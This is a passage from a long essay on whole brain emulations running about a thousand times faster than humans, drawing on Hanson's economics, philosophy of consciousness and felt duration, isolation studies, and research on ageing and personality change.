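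Neither speed nor numbers reliably replace ability. Tadepalli points out that the usual growth model treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one. It therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. One student running at 1,000× has better prospects than a thousand students at ordinary speed, because the fast one has time to finish the degree and then work for centuries, but even that student may not outperform Radford.

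The difference between one fast mind and many copies matters most where new ideas are the main source of growth. Hanson thinks new ideas would matter less in an em economy, which would grow mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as other equipment. He therefore expects fast thinking to add little to growth. For routine production, a thousand ordinary workers are nearly interchangeable with one running a thousand times faster.

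### What employers would pay for

Hanson gives seven considerations that would affect how fast an employer wants an em to run:

1. An em that controls a machine needs to react about as quickly as the machine moves. Smaller bodies move faster, so they need faster minds.
2. Ems that often talk to each other benefit from running at similar speeds. Those that deal with humans would stay near human speed.
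3. Signals take time to travel, and the delay seems longer to a faster em. This is a reason to run more slowly when colleagues are far away.
4. Speed helps in a race against competitors, or when a project would otherwise take a large part of the time in which the economy doubles.
5. A faster em can think through more replies in a negotiation or argument.
6. One em at double speed can do two closely connected tasks that would otherwise take two ems and many conversations. It may be less skilled at one of them, and it loses time switching between them.
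7. An em can rest at high speed to spend less time away from work. If it works at 1,000× and sleeps at 8,000×, its colleagues experience its eight-hour sleep as a one-hour absence.

The fifth consideration can lead to waste. If both sides of a negotiation double their speed, each pays for twice as much thought and neither gains an advantage. The sixth is the strongest argument for using one fast mind instead of several slower ones. Hanson applies it to software as well as management, imagining one very fast em writing all of a large program, perhaps over a whole subjective lifetime.

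Hanson predicts that most ems would soon run within a factor of four of 1,000×, or between 250× and 4,000×. He expects the economy to double every few weeks, which is one reason to run at least that fast. If it doubled every month, a forty-year career at 100× would last through nearly five doublings, and the em's skills would probably be obsolete before it ended. At 1,000×, the same career would take about half a month. The main reason not to run much faster is that ems above 1,000× could no longer talk naturally with people across a large city.

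He also expects speeds to cluster, with each common speed about eight times the next slower one. If 1,000× were a common speed, the neighbouring clusters would be near 125× and 8,000×. An em running at a speed between two clusters would find it awkward to talk with ems in either, and it might have to use hardware designed for a different speed. As cities grew and signals took longer to cross them, the typical speed might slowly fall.

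The prediction of 1,000× is no more reliable than the forecasts behind it. In an economy that grew 3% a year, doubling every 23 years, even a person at ordinary speed would see fewer than two doublings in a forty-year career. Ems might still want to be fast to beat rivals, but they wouldn't need speed to keep their skills useful.

### How far apart a fast team can be

Hanson reckons that ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality when signal delays are shorter than their reaction times. If *t* is the reaction time in subjective seconds, *v* the speed of the signal and *s* the speedup, the greatest distance between two people in a natural conversation is

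*distance = v × t ÷ (2s)*

The distance is divided by 2 because the signal has to travel there and back. A reaction time of a tenth of a second and signals travelling at the speed of light give Hanson's figure of 15 km at 1,000×. In glass fibre, where light is a third slower, every distance is a third shorter.

| Speedup factor | Greatest distance at the speed of light | In glass fibre |
|---|---|---|
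| 1× | 15,000 km | 10,000 km |
| 1,000× | 15 km | 10 km |
| 8,000× | 1.9 km | 1.25 km |
| 1,000,000× | 15 m | 10 m |

Running an emulation eight times faster shrinks the area it can communicate across without a noticeable delay by a factor of 64, leaving far fewer people to talk to. At 1,000,000×, a team would have to fit into one large room to talk without such delays. Even on hardware as efficient as the brain, a team of ten at that speed would give off 200 megawatts of heat.

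Colleagues further apart could still send messages. A signal takes about 56 milliseconds to travel from London to New York and back through fibre, which an emulation running at 1,000× would experience as nearly a minute. That delay is tolerable for written messages but too long for conversation. A thousand copies running at ordinary speed could hold a meeting across most of the planet without noticing the delay.

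### One boss instead of 21

Hanson illustrates the value of speed in management with a firm of 256 workers. They work in teams of four, each with a line boss, which makes 64 line bosses. If every higher manager also supervises four people, the firm needs another 16 bosses, then 4 vice-presidents and a chief executive. Hanson replaces these 21 upper managers with one em running at about 21×. The firm uses as much computing as before, but it has three levels instead of five, and one person now knows what 21 people used to know between them.

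In each outside hour, the boss has 21 subjective hours, or almost 20 minutes for each of the 64 line bosses. Hanson suggests that subordinates could speed up temporarily to match the boss during meetings. A 20-minute meeting would then take a line boss away from the team for less than a minute. At ordinary speed, the 64 meetings would take the boss 21 hours.

One critic asked why only the boss should be fast. The firm could run everyone at 16× and employ 16 workers, 4 line bosses and a chief executive. They would do almost the same amount of thinking in the same time, with 21 people to coordinate instead of 321, and would need only a fifteenth of the memory.

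Hanson replied that faster ems have to be closer together to talk naturally, so they need more expensive space. This reply is weak if the slower workers run at human speed, because ems at 16× could talk naturally over more than 900 km. It is stronger if the workers already run at 1,000×, since at 16,000× the range would be less than a kilometre. Hanson also argued that most tasks need to be done at a particular time, and finishing much sooner earns little. For example, a worker can't answer a customer's question before the customer asks it.

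Another reply is that the workers may have different skills. If the firm translates a book into 256 languages and each worker knows one of them, 16 fast translators replacing those workers would each have to learn 15 more languages. They would have enough subjective time, but the firm would have to pay for the years of study.

The saving in memory matters a lot on hardware like the memo's and hardly at all under Hanson's own cost estimates, but the saving in coordination doesn't depend on the hardware. If the difficulty of coordinating people grows faster than their number, as Brooks's law implies, the critic's firm should work better than Hanson's whenever the workers are interchangeable and spend most of their time thinking. Hanson's mixture of speeds makes more sense when workers have to keep pace with outside events or have skills that are hard to learn.

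### What copies can do that speed cannot

A fast mind that does jobs one after another carries the memory of each one into the next. This usually helps, but it can also trap the mind in an early mistake. Copies can start from different assumptions, with no memory of each other's failures. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of a thousand attempts will almost certainly succeed.

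Copies of the same person are not independent, though. A thousand of them might come up with only 20 different ideas, each repeated 50 times. With only 20 different attempts, the chance of at least one success falls to 18%. The company could give the copies different training before they start, or emulate several different people. Hanson expects em teams to combine varied thinking styles and sources of information for similar reasons.

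Copies can also check each other's work. People rereading their own argument often see what they meant to write, while a copy that split off before the work began would come to it fresh. It would still share the author's older blind spots, so it would be better at catching slips than at questioning shared beliefs. One such reader may be enough, and it doesn't have to run all the time. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so a company could start up an old copy for an hour when it needed a second opinion.

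Another advantage of short-lived copies is that they don't need to rest. Hanson calls a copy a "spur" if it starts work fresh and ends or retires within the working day, and he estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three. He expects a longer-lived em to work about 12 hours in each subjective day, so a thousand subjective years would contain only about 500 years of work. One fast mind would therefore get less done than a thousand copies run as spurs. But what a spur learns is lost when it ends, so spurs are better suited to routine tasks than to research that builds on itself for years.

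Some jobs need someone in many places at once. A thousand copies can each sit with a patient and respond to every change of expression. One mind running at 1,000× could give each of those patients one subjective second per second of real time, but it would have to remember a thousand conversations and keep switching between them. If it stayed with each patient for 100 subjective seconds, each would wait more than a minute and a half of real time between turns.

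A company that can change an emulation's speed could combine speed and copying on the same project. Suppose ten years of planning must happen in order and another 990 years of work can be divided. A thousand copies at ordinary speed would need eleven years, because most would be idle during the planning. One mind at 1,000× could finish the planning in less than four days and then split into a thousand ordinary-speed copies for the rest. The project would take one year, the same as for a single fast mind, but the second stage would have the benefits of many workers. Moving an emulation between fast and slow hardware would add some cost, which Hanson thinks could be substantial.

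### Speed and status

In Hanson's em society, speed is a mark of rank. Hanson expects individual wages to be more equal than today, but speeds and lifespans much less equal. Faster ems would tend to be bosses and owners, hear news first and have more time to prepare for an argument. Because speeds would cluster, these advantages would divide ems into distinct classes. Bosses might hide their own feelings while reading their subordinates' emotions directly from the hardware. Hanson also considers weighting votes by speed, so that an em at 8,000× might have eight times as many votes as one at 1,000×.

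These predictions depend on Hanson's assumptions. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumes that cheap copying pushes wages down towards the cost of hardware, so few workers can afford extra speed, and that nobody can redesign the brain in a way that makes speed less useful. A government could change the outcome by rationing computing time equally, or by taxing fast ems to speed up slower ones.

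A slow em could live as comfortably as a fast one because it pays no more for each subjective hour, but it would get less done in each calendar day. It would also face more risk from events outside its control. If the em era lasted two years, an em running at 1,000× human speed could live through 2,000 subjective years, while one running at a millionth of human speed would experience about a minute.

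Slow ems, on the other hand, have an advantage in saving. If investments doubled every month, an em at 1,000× human speed would wait 83 subjective years for its money to double, while one at human speed would wait a month. Hanson expects society to trust a few slow ems with capital for the long term. But their wealth would be safe only if faster ems kept respecting their property for what felt to the faster ems like centuries.

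The model also assumes that ems would care about rank much as people do. In an assessment of *The Age of Em*, Econlib (2016) objected that the whole analysis tacitly treats ems as fully human. It also estimated that only about 2% of the book concerns the lives of biological humans, who could not speed up and would rank near the bottom of a society ordered by speed.

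## Perception, body and company at a thousand times speed

Hanson can treat ems as human because he assumes that each one keeps the mental habits of the person it copies, however fast it runs. The usual argument is that a uniform speedup takes the emulated brain through the same states in the same order. If a person's psychology depends only on which states occur and how each leads to the next, then the emulation has the same psychology at any speed. In a world sped up by the same factor, it would notice nothing odd, since tea would seem to cool at the usual rate and an afternoon would feel as long as usual.

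### Whether a fast mind would notice

The brain states stay the same only if the brain receives the same inputs at the same points in the sequence, so the argument works only if the world runs equally fast. In that case, the emulation could not notice its speed, because noticing would require a new thought, such as "that was quick", and a new thought would be a different brain state.

Experience is harder to settle, because someone could accept all this and still doubt that the fast version feels the same, or feels anything. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle that any two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. He defines that organisation by a system's parts, the possible states of each part, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and inputs, without specifying a rate. In *A Computational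 Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he argues that a mind is unchanged by stretching the system, replacing its neurons with equivalent chips, or making any other change that preserves the pattern of cause and effect. A uniform speedup would seem to be such a change.

He makes an exception for mental properties that depend partly on the surroundings, such as knowledge. A 1,000× emulation might believe that a week has passed when clocks outside have advanced only ten minutes. Its brain would be in the same state as the brain of someone who was right about the date.

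In his main argument, Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons with chips one at a time. If silicon could not support experience, the person's experience would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade while they went on describing bright colours and loud noises. Chalmers finds both very implausible. Each chip has to keep time with the neurons around it, so the argument covers a change of material but not of speed, though it is easy to adapt. A conscious emulation could start at ordinary speed and be sped up by 1% at a time, reaching 1,000× after about 700 steps. If its experience faded along the way, it would at some point be reporting vivid experiences while having faint ones.

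In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Andreas Mogensen (2025) suggests that experience may be a pattern of activity in a brain, and that it is vague how much silicon something can contain and still be a brain. There would then be no fact, partway through the replacement, about whether the person is conscious. This doesn't transfer easily to speed, since the emulation is made of the same material at every step. It does undermine the starting point, because if experience requires a biological brain, the emulation never had any experience.

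Mogensen also says that functional duplicates must be in corresponding states at corresponding times. Chalmers's principle covers a fast emulation if times correspond by their place in the sequence of states, but not if they correspond by clock time, because then the emulation is not a functional duplicate.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks timing may matter. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes his description of ordinary computation: "There could be a microsecond or a million years between any state transition". In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth argues that brain activity, by contrast, could depend on fine timing, electrical fields, metabolism and chemicals such as nitric oxide that spread freely through tissue.

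If these things affect what neurons do, a faithful emulation has to model them, and it can speed up the model along with everything else. If experience needs the real chemistry, no emulation on a conventional chip has experiences at any speed. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel finds neither of the two main versions of that view entirely compelling in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026). Speed by itself would affect whether an emulation has experiences only if experience depended on how quickly things happen in physical time, and nobody has shown that it does. In *The Place of Time in Cognition*, Weiskopf (2004) examines the related complaint that models of the mind as a program leave out time, and concludes that the dispute is really about whether differently built systems can share a mental state.

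### How much experience fits into an outside second

A four-year prison sentence would last 4,000 subjective years for a 1,000× emulation if the court counted calendar years, but only 35 hours of outside time if it counted subjective years. Some philosophers hold that subjective length is what counts whenever the length of an experience matters morally. On that view, an hour of pain that the emulation experiences in 3.6 seconds is as bad as an hour of pain for anyone else, and the emulation can suffer or enjoy a thousand times as much in each outside second as a mind running in real time.

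Mogensen argues against this in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025). He imagines that researchers record the whole life of a woman, Simone, and then simulate it at several speeds. Many people find it obvious that every run contains the same amount of pleasure and pain, because Simone could never tell which run she was in. Mogensen replies with two much simpler minds that feel only a constant pain, one for one second and the other for two. Each moment *t* of the shorter pain can be paired with the moment 2*t* of the longer one, and the minds could not detect a difference within any pair. Yet the longer pain is surely worse, so two pains can differ in how bad they are even when they are impossible to tell apart from the inside.

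Mogensen also asks what it could mean for time to feel longer. One theory is that people compare the pace of their thoughts with the pace of events. Another is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and more frames feel like more time. He finds both plausible but sees no reason why either should make a pain worse in itself. The frames might matter if pain came in bursts of *x* milliseconds with gaps of *y* milliseconds between them, since more frames could fill the gaps. But that could increase the pain by a factor of at most 1 + *y/x*, which is double if the bursts and gaps are equally long.

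His two-second example works less well for digital emulations. A reader of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of the paper, pointed out that slowing a processor's clock only lengthens the pauses between operations. If nothing happens in the pauses, it is hard to see how they could add pain. Mogensen gives a 10% to 30% chance that differences in the rate of experience between animal species matter morally, and says his view is not very stable.

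### The outside world in slow motion

An emulation with work to do can't stay in its own virtual world. When it looks at the physical world through a camera, ordinary events seem to take a very long time.

| Outside event | At 10× | At 100× | At 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cup falls from a table | 4 seconds | 39 seconds | 6.5 minutes |
| Someone says a one-second word | 10 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes |
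| A phone call lasts ten minutes | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 7 days |
| A colleague sleeps for eight hours | 3.3 days | 33 days | 11 months |

For an emulation running at 1,000×, a dropped cup falls less than two centimetres in the first subjective minute. A person walking across the room moves 1.4 millimetres per subjective second, about the pace of a snail.

The world would also look dim, because the camera would collect only a thousandth of the usual light in each subjective second. A well-lit office would seem only a little brighter than a moonlit field. A lamp that flickers 100 times a second would brighten and dim every ten subjective seconds, and ordinary video would show a new picture every 17 subjective seconds or more. Most of the sound in speech is below 8,000 vibrations per second, which would slow to below 8 per second, too low to hear. To understand a speaker, the emulation would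 have to record the whole sentence and play it back faster.

No animal perceives the world at anything like this pace. People stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes per second, and Mogensen cites limits of 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and 200 to 350 for bees, dragonflies and flies. The highest of these is about six times the human limit, while an emulation at 1,000× could in principle follow 60,000 flashes per second.

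The slow motion that people sometimes report in emergencies is a poor guide to what a fast emulation would experience. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. But when researchers tested people during a frightening free fall, they found no sign that they could see faster changes than usual. A fast emulation would see such changes if its camera were fast enough.

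### A simulated body and surroundings

A slow body would disable a fast emulation, whereas slow senses would only be a nuisance. When a person raises an arm, the brain begins to feel the movement within a fraction of a second and uses that feedback to guide the rest of it. If a 1,000× emulation controlled a full-sized robot arm that took half a second to rise, it would wait more than eight subjective minutes and would probably feel paralysed. Balance and eye movements depend on even quicker feedback, so the simulated body and its surroundings have to run as fast as the brain.

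Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two standards for simulating a body and its surroundings. An adequate simulation gives the brain enough of the right signals to function, while a convincing one is hard or impossible to tell from reality. In 2008 they thought video-game technology could already supply adequate surroundings. They suggest that a person might adapt to these but would probably find them confining or lacking in sensation. That matters more to a fast mind, because one calendar month in a dull room at 1,000× lasts about 83 subjective years.

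Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a complete body in real time takes on the order of a hundred trillion operations per second, mostly to model some 600 muscles, and that convincing surroundings take several hundred trillion more. Vision needs the largest share. Smell and taste probably need little computation except inside the mouth, where the texture of food matters. Designers could save computation where people don't look closely. In one experiment they cite, people missed a 20% change in an object's length when they weren't paying attention to it, and a 3% change when they were.

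The computing needed for the brain, body and surroundings grows by the same factor as the emulation speeds up, so body and surroundings together still take around a thousandth of the total or less, even with the simplest brain model that the roadmap's workshop favoured. Delays are a bigger problem. Realistic touch may need a thousand updates a second, which becomes a million a second at 1,000×. That leaves one microsecond for each update, about the time a message takes to cross a single link in the LineShine supercomputer. The computer simulating the emulation's fingertips would therefore have to be very close to the one simulating its brain.

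### Why a physical body would be tiny

Some jobs need a physical body. Hanson says that the faster an em runs, the smaller its natural body, and that an em at 1,000× would have one about a millimetre tall.

The reason is that small things move back and forth faster than large ones. A short ruler held over the edge of a desk vibrates faster than a long one. If two objects have the same shape and material, and one is a thousandth of the length, it vibrates a thousand times faster. The same rule applies to limbs. If a body of length *L* makes a movement in time *T*, the stress in its muscles and joints follows

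*stress ∝ density × (L/T)²*

A full-sized body that moved a thousand times faster would have to withstand a million times the stress. Its hand, which might normally move at a metre per second, would travel at about three times the speed of sound. If the body also shrinks a thousandfold, its parts move at their original speed (*L/T* is unchanged), so the stress stays the same. A person 1.7 metres tall would become a robot 1.7 millimetres tall. Some biting midges, which are about this size, already move this fast, beating their wings around a thousand times a second.

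Hanson mentions that gravity would seem weaker and winds stronger to an em in such a body. The robot would take 19 subjective seconds to fall from its own height, compared with 0.6 seconds for a person, as if gravity were a thousand times weaker. The force of the wind depends on the body's surface area, which shrinks less than its weight, so a breeze would push the robot a thousand times harder relative to its weight than it would push a person. The robot would probably have to grip the floor as an insect does.

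The robot would also be weak. Strength depends on the cross-section of a muscle, so if a person can lift 50 kilograms, the robot could lift a twentieth of a gram. It could assemble tiny machines but not pick up a test tube. To handle anything built to human scale, the em would have to direct larger, slower machines and wait for them. Unless hardware shrank enormously, the em's brain would not fit inside the robot, so it would control the robot by radio from nearby. Hanson expects most ems to work and relax in virtual reality, where these limits don't apply.

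### Talking to people who are a thousand times slower

An emulation running a thousand times faster than real time waits about 17 minutes, by its own clock, for an answer that takes a person outside one second to give. An astronaut on Mars would face a similar wait to hear back from Earth, since a radio signal takes between about 6 and 44 minutes to make the round trip, depending on where the planets are.

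The emulation would have a harder time talking to people on Earth than an astronaut on Mars does, because the astronaut's colleagues think and speak at the astronaut's own pace. An hour's recorded talk reaches the astronaut late but takes only an hour to watch. The emulation would have to wait 42 subjective days for the speaker to finish. If a colleague thinks for a minute before answering a question, the emulation waits 17 hours, and if the colleague takes a week's holiday, it waits 19 years.

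Even short communication delays cause trouble. Natalie Kintz and colleagues tested them during a 166-day mission on the International Space Station and published the results in 2016. Three astronauts and 18 support staff did some tasks with normal communication and others with a 50-second delay in each direction. With the delay, the crew reported lower well-being and worse communication, and individuals were more stressed and frustrated. Interviews suggested that the delay most affected tasks that required a lot of discussion or gave the crew little freedom to decide for themselves. Only three astronauts took part, but their 100-second round trip was a tenth of the delay a 1,000× emulation would face if everyone outside took a second to answer.

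Studies of confinement provide more evidence about living with such delays for months. In the Mars-500 experiment, which ended in 2011, six men spent 520 days in sealed chambers in Moscow. For part of that time, messages to mission control took up to about 12 minutes each way. Mathias Basner and colleagues reported in 2014 that the men reacted very differently. One had symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks. Another developed lasting insomnia and was often less alert as a result. The two men with the most stress and exhaustion accounted for 85% of the reported conflicts, while two others showed no problems. The crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with each other.

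Winter crews in Antarctica have been studied in larger numbers. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues interviewed 313 people who had spent a winter at two American stations in the 1990s, and about 5% met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. Milder problems are much more common. In an earlier winter at one of those stations, nearly two-thirds of the people Palinkas questioned had slept badly and about half had had trouble concentrating or remembering things. The harm does not seem to last. A follow-up of American navy men found that those who had wintered there were later hospitalized less often than men who had qualified but not gone.

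At 1,000×, 520 subjective days take twelve and a half hours of outside time, so an emulation that someone left running overnight could experience an isolation as long as Mars-500. Eight months of Antarctic winter would take about six hours.

The crews were mostly healthy people who had passed a selection process. They had each other for company and knew when they would go home. An emulation running alone at 1,000× would be more isolated than any of them, so the studies probably understate its difficulties. However, it could pause or slow down, unlike a crew wintering in Antarctica.

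### Company at the same speed

Having other emulations at the same speed would change this a great deal. If their hardware is close enough together, they can talk and interrupt each other without delay, and eat together in a simulated café. The space station results would then apply only to their dealings with outsiders.

Hanson notes that simulated characters who can hold an intelligent conversation usually take too much computing to use as background in virtual reality. A convincing friend takes about as much computing as the emulation itself, so a village of 200 needs 200 times the brain hardware of one resident. A group of six would need far less hardware, but it would bring back the conditions of Mars-500, including the risk that a couple of people cause most of the quarrels.

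Closed groups can also fall into groupthink, which Branwen expects in the sealed room. A fast community would hear only one day of outside criticism every 2.7 subjective years. The Mars-500 crew's disputes with mission control suggest that the fast community might also come to see slow outsiders as obstructive. A crew of six is weak evidence for this, and mission control was also giving them orders, which causes friction regardless of speed.

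Members who still have family outside would face a harder choice. An emulation can slow down to ordinary speed and talk to its sister for an hour without delay or distortion, but six weeks will pass for its friends still running at a thousand times speed.

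## Centuries of experience in a few months

At 1,000×, a calendar month lasts about 83 subjective years. Jeanne Calment's 122 years, the longest human life on record, would pass in 45 days. The isolation studies followed people for a year and a half at most, so they provide little evidence about a mind in its second or third century. The closest evidence comes from how people change over sixty or seventy years, and there are only models and arguments for longer spans.

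### Three meanings of "psychologically human"

A mind can be human in three ways. Its memory, attention, emotions and learning can work as they do in a human brain. Its feelings and conduct can stay within the range that people show. Or it can have a recognisably human life, with a youth, a middle and an end, among people who grow older alongside it. A monk who spends sixty years alone in a cave has an ordinary human mind, even though his life is very unusual.

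An emulation running at 1,000× stops following the normal human life course within weeks. It reaches the age of 150 while its parents have barely aged. Its brain should still work like a human one as long as the model remains accurate over centuries of subjective time. Its feelings and behavior are the hardest to predict, because they depend on how far an ordinary brain can drift with many times the usual experience.

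### How much people change in a lifetime

Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism, which is a tendency towards worry and low mood. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022) combined long-term studies of these traits. One part of the analysis, covering 178,503 people, examined whether those who scored highest in a group still did so years later. This kind of stability rose through early life and levelled off in young adulthood, with little sign of a further rise after 25. So as adults get older, their rankings relative to each other keep changing at roughly the same rate.

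Over very long periods, little of the original ranking may be left. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016) traced Scottish people whose teachers had rated them in about 1950 on six characteristics, including perseverance and self-confidence. At 77, 174 of them rated themselves on the same six. None of the ratings correlated significantly across the 63 years, though a more complex analysis that allowed for differences between the raters did find that stable moods at 14 went with stable moods at 77. Teachers and pensioners probably use such scales differently, so the true stability may be higher. Harris and colleagues also cite a study of Harvard graduates, whose scores at about 22 and 67 had correlations between 0.19 and 0.38.

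After three centuries, an emulation's personality might therefore be very different from that of the person it was copied from. This matters a great deal to anyone who chose that person for their judgement or loyalty. But the new personality could still be well within the human range, as when a shy person becomes outgoing.

Average trait levels drift too. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) use eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants to estimate that between the ages of 15 and 90, extraversion falls by 0.78 standard deviations and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rises by 0.48. Extraversion therefore falls by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per year, which over a thousand years would leave an emulation ten standard deviations below its starting point, far outside anything seen in people. There's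 no good reason to expect the rate to hold for that long, since some of the change probably comes from jobs, children and failing health, which an emulation might not have. Still, a drift that is modest over a lifetime could take a mind out of the human range over a thousand years unless something stops it.

### Old brains and full ones

Mental abilities change more predictably than personality. Fluid abilities, such as solving unfamiliar problems, peak early, while crystallised abilities, which draw on knowledge, last longer. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,660 adults on the latest version of a standard intelligence test. Fluid reasoning and processing speed were highest at ages 20 to 24, and verbal comprehension at 45 to 54. All three fell steeply after 75. The study compared people born decades apart, although it adjusted for differences in education.

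If the decline comes from ageing cells and blood vessels, an emulation's designers can avoid it by leaving ageing out of the model. They would have to, since at 1,000× an emulated 40-year-old who aged normally would reach 90 in about 18 days. But if people slow down because they have learned so much, an emulation will slow down too, even if its cells stay young.

Michael Ramscar and colleagues argue in *The myth of cognitive decline* (2014) that learning explains much of the typical pattern in older adults' test results, because searching memory takes more work as experience grows. Their computer models reproduced that pattern simply by acquiring more knowledge.

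Ramscar, Sun and colleagues, in *The mismeasurement of mind*, apply the idea to a test in which people memorise arbitrary pairs of words, such as "jury" and "eagle". Average scores fall from 78% for people in their twenties to 70% for people in their thirties, which is early for a brain to be wearing out. The researchers simulated the test with a standard learning rule:

*change in link = r × (λ − ΣV)*

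The link runs from a cue word to a second word. *λ* is 1 if the second word appears and 0 if it doesn't, *ΣV* is how strongly all the cues present predicted it, and *r* sets the speed of learning. In the simulation, "jury" often came with "duty" or "summons", and "eagle" often came with "baby". The link from "jury" to "eagle" weakened and eventually became negative, so a learner would have to undo that negative link before learning the pair. This happened even though the capacity to learn stayed constant, as it would in an emulation that doesn't age.

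If the theory is right, people with less experience of a language should do better at such pairs. Ramscar and colleagues tested groups of 20 and found that Chinese speakers aged 38 to 53 beat native German speakers of similar age at learning German pairs. But the Chinese speakers did worse in German on the hardest pairs. This fits the theory poorly, because experience should make those pairs hardest for native speakers. The researchers suggest that the bilinguals turned to Chinese for help with those pairs and that it interfered.

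The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt objected that Ramscar's model leaves out forgetting. Neurocritic's *Hot Topic* (2014) quotes his unflattering comparison with the Homer Simpson model of memory: "Every time I learn something new it pushes something out". If memory has a fixed size, thinking stops getting slower once memory is full. The difference may be small for a person of 80, but it determines whether an emulation of 800 keeps getting slower or settles at a steady pace and loses its early memories.

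Others accept only part of Ramscar's case. MindBlog's *The myth of cognitive decline with aging* (2014) finds it relevant to recalling words but not to declines in attention and processing speed. Denise Park, who studies ageing at the University of Texas at Dallas, told Brink (2014), in *An Aging Brain Is Still Pretty Smart*, that even healthy brains shrink with age in areas used for memory and reasoning. Park thinks both causes may operate, and that a larger store of knowledge helps people compensate. *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort* reports that older people gathered evidence more slowly when recognising emotions, a task that a large vocabulary should hardly slow. However, a possible link to brain structure was not significant after statistical correction.

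Wulff, De Deyne and colleagues conclude that the contribution of experience to cognitive ageing remains unclear. In *Using Network Science to Understand the Aging Lexicon* (2022), they had four younger and four older adults give 10,800 word associations each. The older adults' networks contained more words, with fewer links per word. But a larger comparison, *Structural differences in the semantic networks of younger and older adults*, found that the shape of people's networks was only weakly related to how well they performed.

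Slowness is also different from rigidity. *Prediction in the Aging Brain* reviews evidence that older adults find it harder to learn new combinations and to unlearn recent ones that no longer apply. But in *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change*, Cain and Ryskin (2025) asked people aged 63 to 92 to judge how closely words were related, including words whose use had changed since the 1950s. Their answers fitted recent usage best, as younger people's did, and showed little trace of the older meanings. Perhaps older people struggle with an arbitrary list in a laboratory but keep up with changes they meet every day for years. An emulation that doesn't age would probably avoid some of the usual decline, but the rest might appear as difficulty with anything that contradicts its long experience.

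### Hanson's retirement age

Hanson expects that within a few subjective centuries, ems will become too inflexible to compete with younger ems and will retire. He compares brains to other complex adaptive systems, which tend to become harder to adapt to a new environment as they adapt to their current one. For example, after thirty years of patches that each rely on earlier ones, a company's accounting software can be cheaper to replace than to change.

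The analogy makes some loss of flexibility plausible, but it can't show when that loss would occur. No brain has worked for 200 years, and the evidence on experience and ageing is too unsettled to extrapolate that far. Retirement, as Hanson describes it, also has an economic cause, since an em slightly worse than a younger rival could lose its job in a competitive market while still being capable of doing it. Hanson puts peak productivity at a subjective age of 50 or more, and expects older ems to be calmer, more trusting and less inclined to lie or commit crimes, much as older people are. Once retired, they could live very cheaply by running slowly.

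If Hanson is roughly right, a single engineer can't do a thousand years of good work in a calendar year. At 1,000×, three subjective centuries pass in 110 days, so a year-long project would need three or four engineers in succession. Each could start as a fresh copy of the same person, but would have to learn the earlier results from notes. The project would then lose some of the continuous memory that gives one fast mind an advantage over many copies.

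### Williams and the tedium of a long life

Moravec raised the possibility that even a mind that stays flexible might get bored. The philosopher Bernard Williams had already argued that any endless life would become unbearable. His 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case* discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir that keeps her at 42. After 300 years at that age, she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses another dose and dies.

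Williams thinks this would be a problem for anyone. People have what he calls categorical desires, such as raising a child or finishing a book, which give them a reason to go on living. Other desires, such as wanting to be free of pain, matter only if the person is going to live anyway. Someone with a fixed character has a limited set of categorical desires and would eventually use them up in an endless life. If their character changes enough to supply new ones, they escape boredom, but Williams doubts that their future aims would be related closely enough to their present ones to give them a reason to want that future.

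John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures don't run out. A person may want to climb a particular mountain only once, but good meals, music and the company of friends can stay enjoyable for ever if they are spaced out. In 2009, Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa distinguished boredom with a particular situation from habitual boredom with everything, and argued that repetition alone does not produce the habitual kind. Williams's worry about changing character also seems to apply to ordinary lives. Few ten-year-olds care about the things they will care about at fifty, but that is no reason for them not to want to grow up.

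These replies are strong against the claim that boredom is inevitable. They are weaker as a forecast for a fast emulation, because running fast, unlike living long, leaves it with little new material from outside. Someone who lived from 1700 to 2000 would have heard Mozart, jazz and punk when they were new. An emulation that lives through three centuries at 1,000× gets less than four months of new music, news and books from outside. Unless it belongs to a large community running at its own speed, it must find or make almost everything new for itself. However, an emulation with a thousand years of work ahead does not face eternity, and it can stop if it has had enough.

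Samuel Scheffler raised a different concern in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). People understand their lives as a series of stages, each with its own tasks, and they decide what matters partly because time is short. A 600-year-old emulation might enjoy every day and still have no use for ideas like a promising start, a midlife change of career or a last chance. Its feelings could all be human, but it would have to work out their purpose without the usual stages of life to guide it.

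### Growing apart from people outside

After a century at 1,000×, people outside are five weeks older. An emulation that worked alone would have had a hundred years to forget their voices, while they would remember last month's conversation. Even regular visits would leave long gaps for the emulation. Suppose it slows to ordinary speed for one hour each day to talk to its husband. It lives through 2.6 subjective years between visits. After five weeks of these daily conversations, it has lived through 96 subjective years and spent about 36 hours of them with him.

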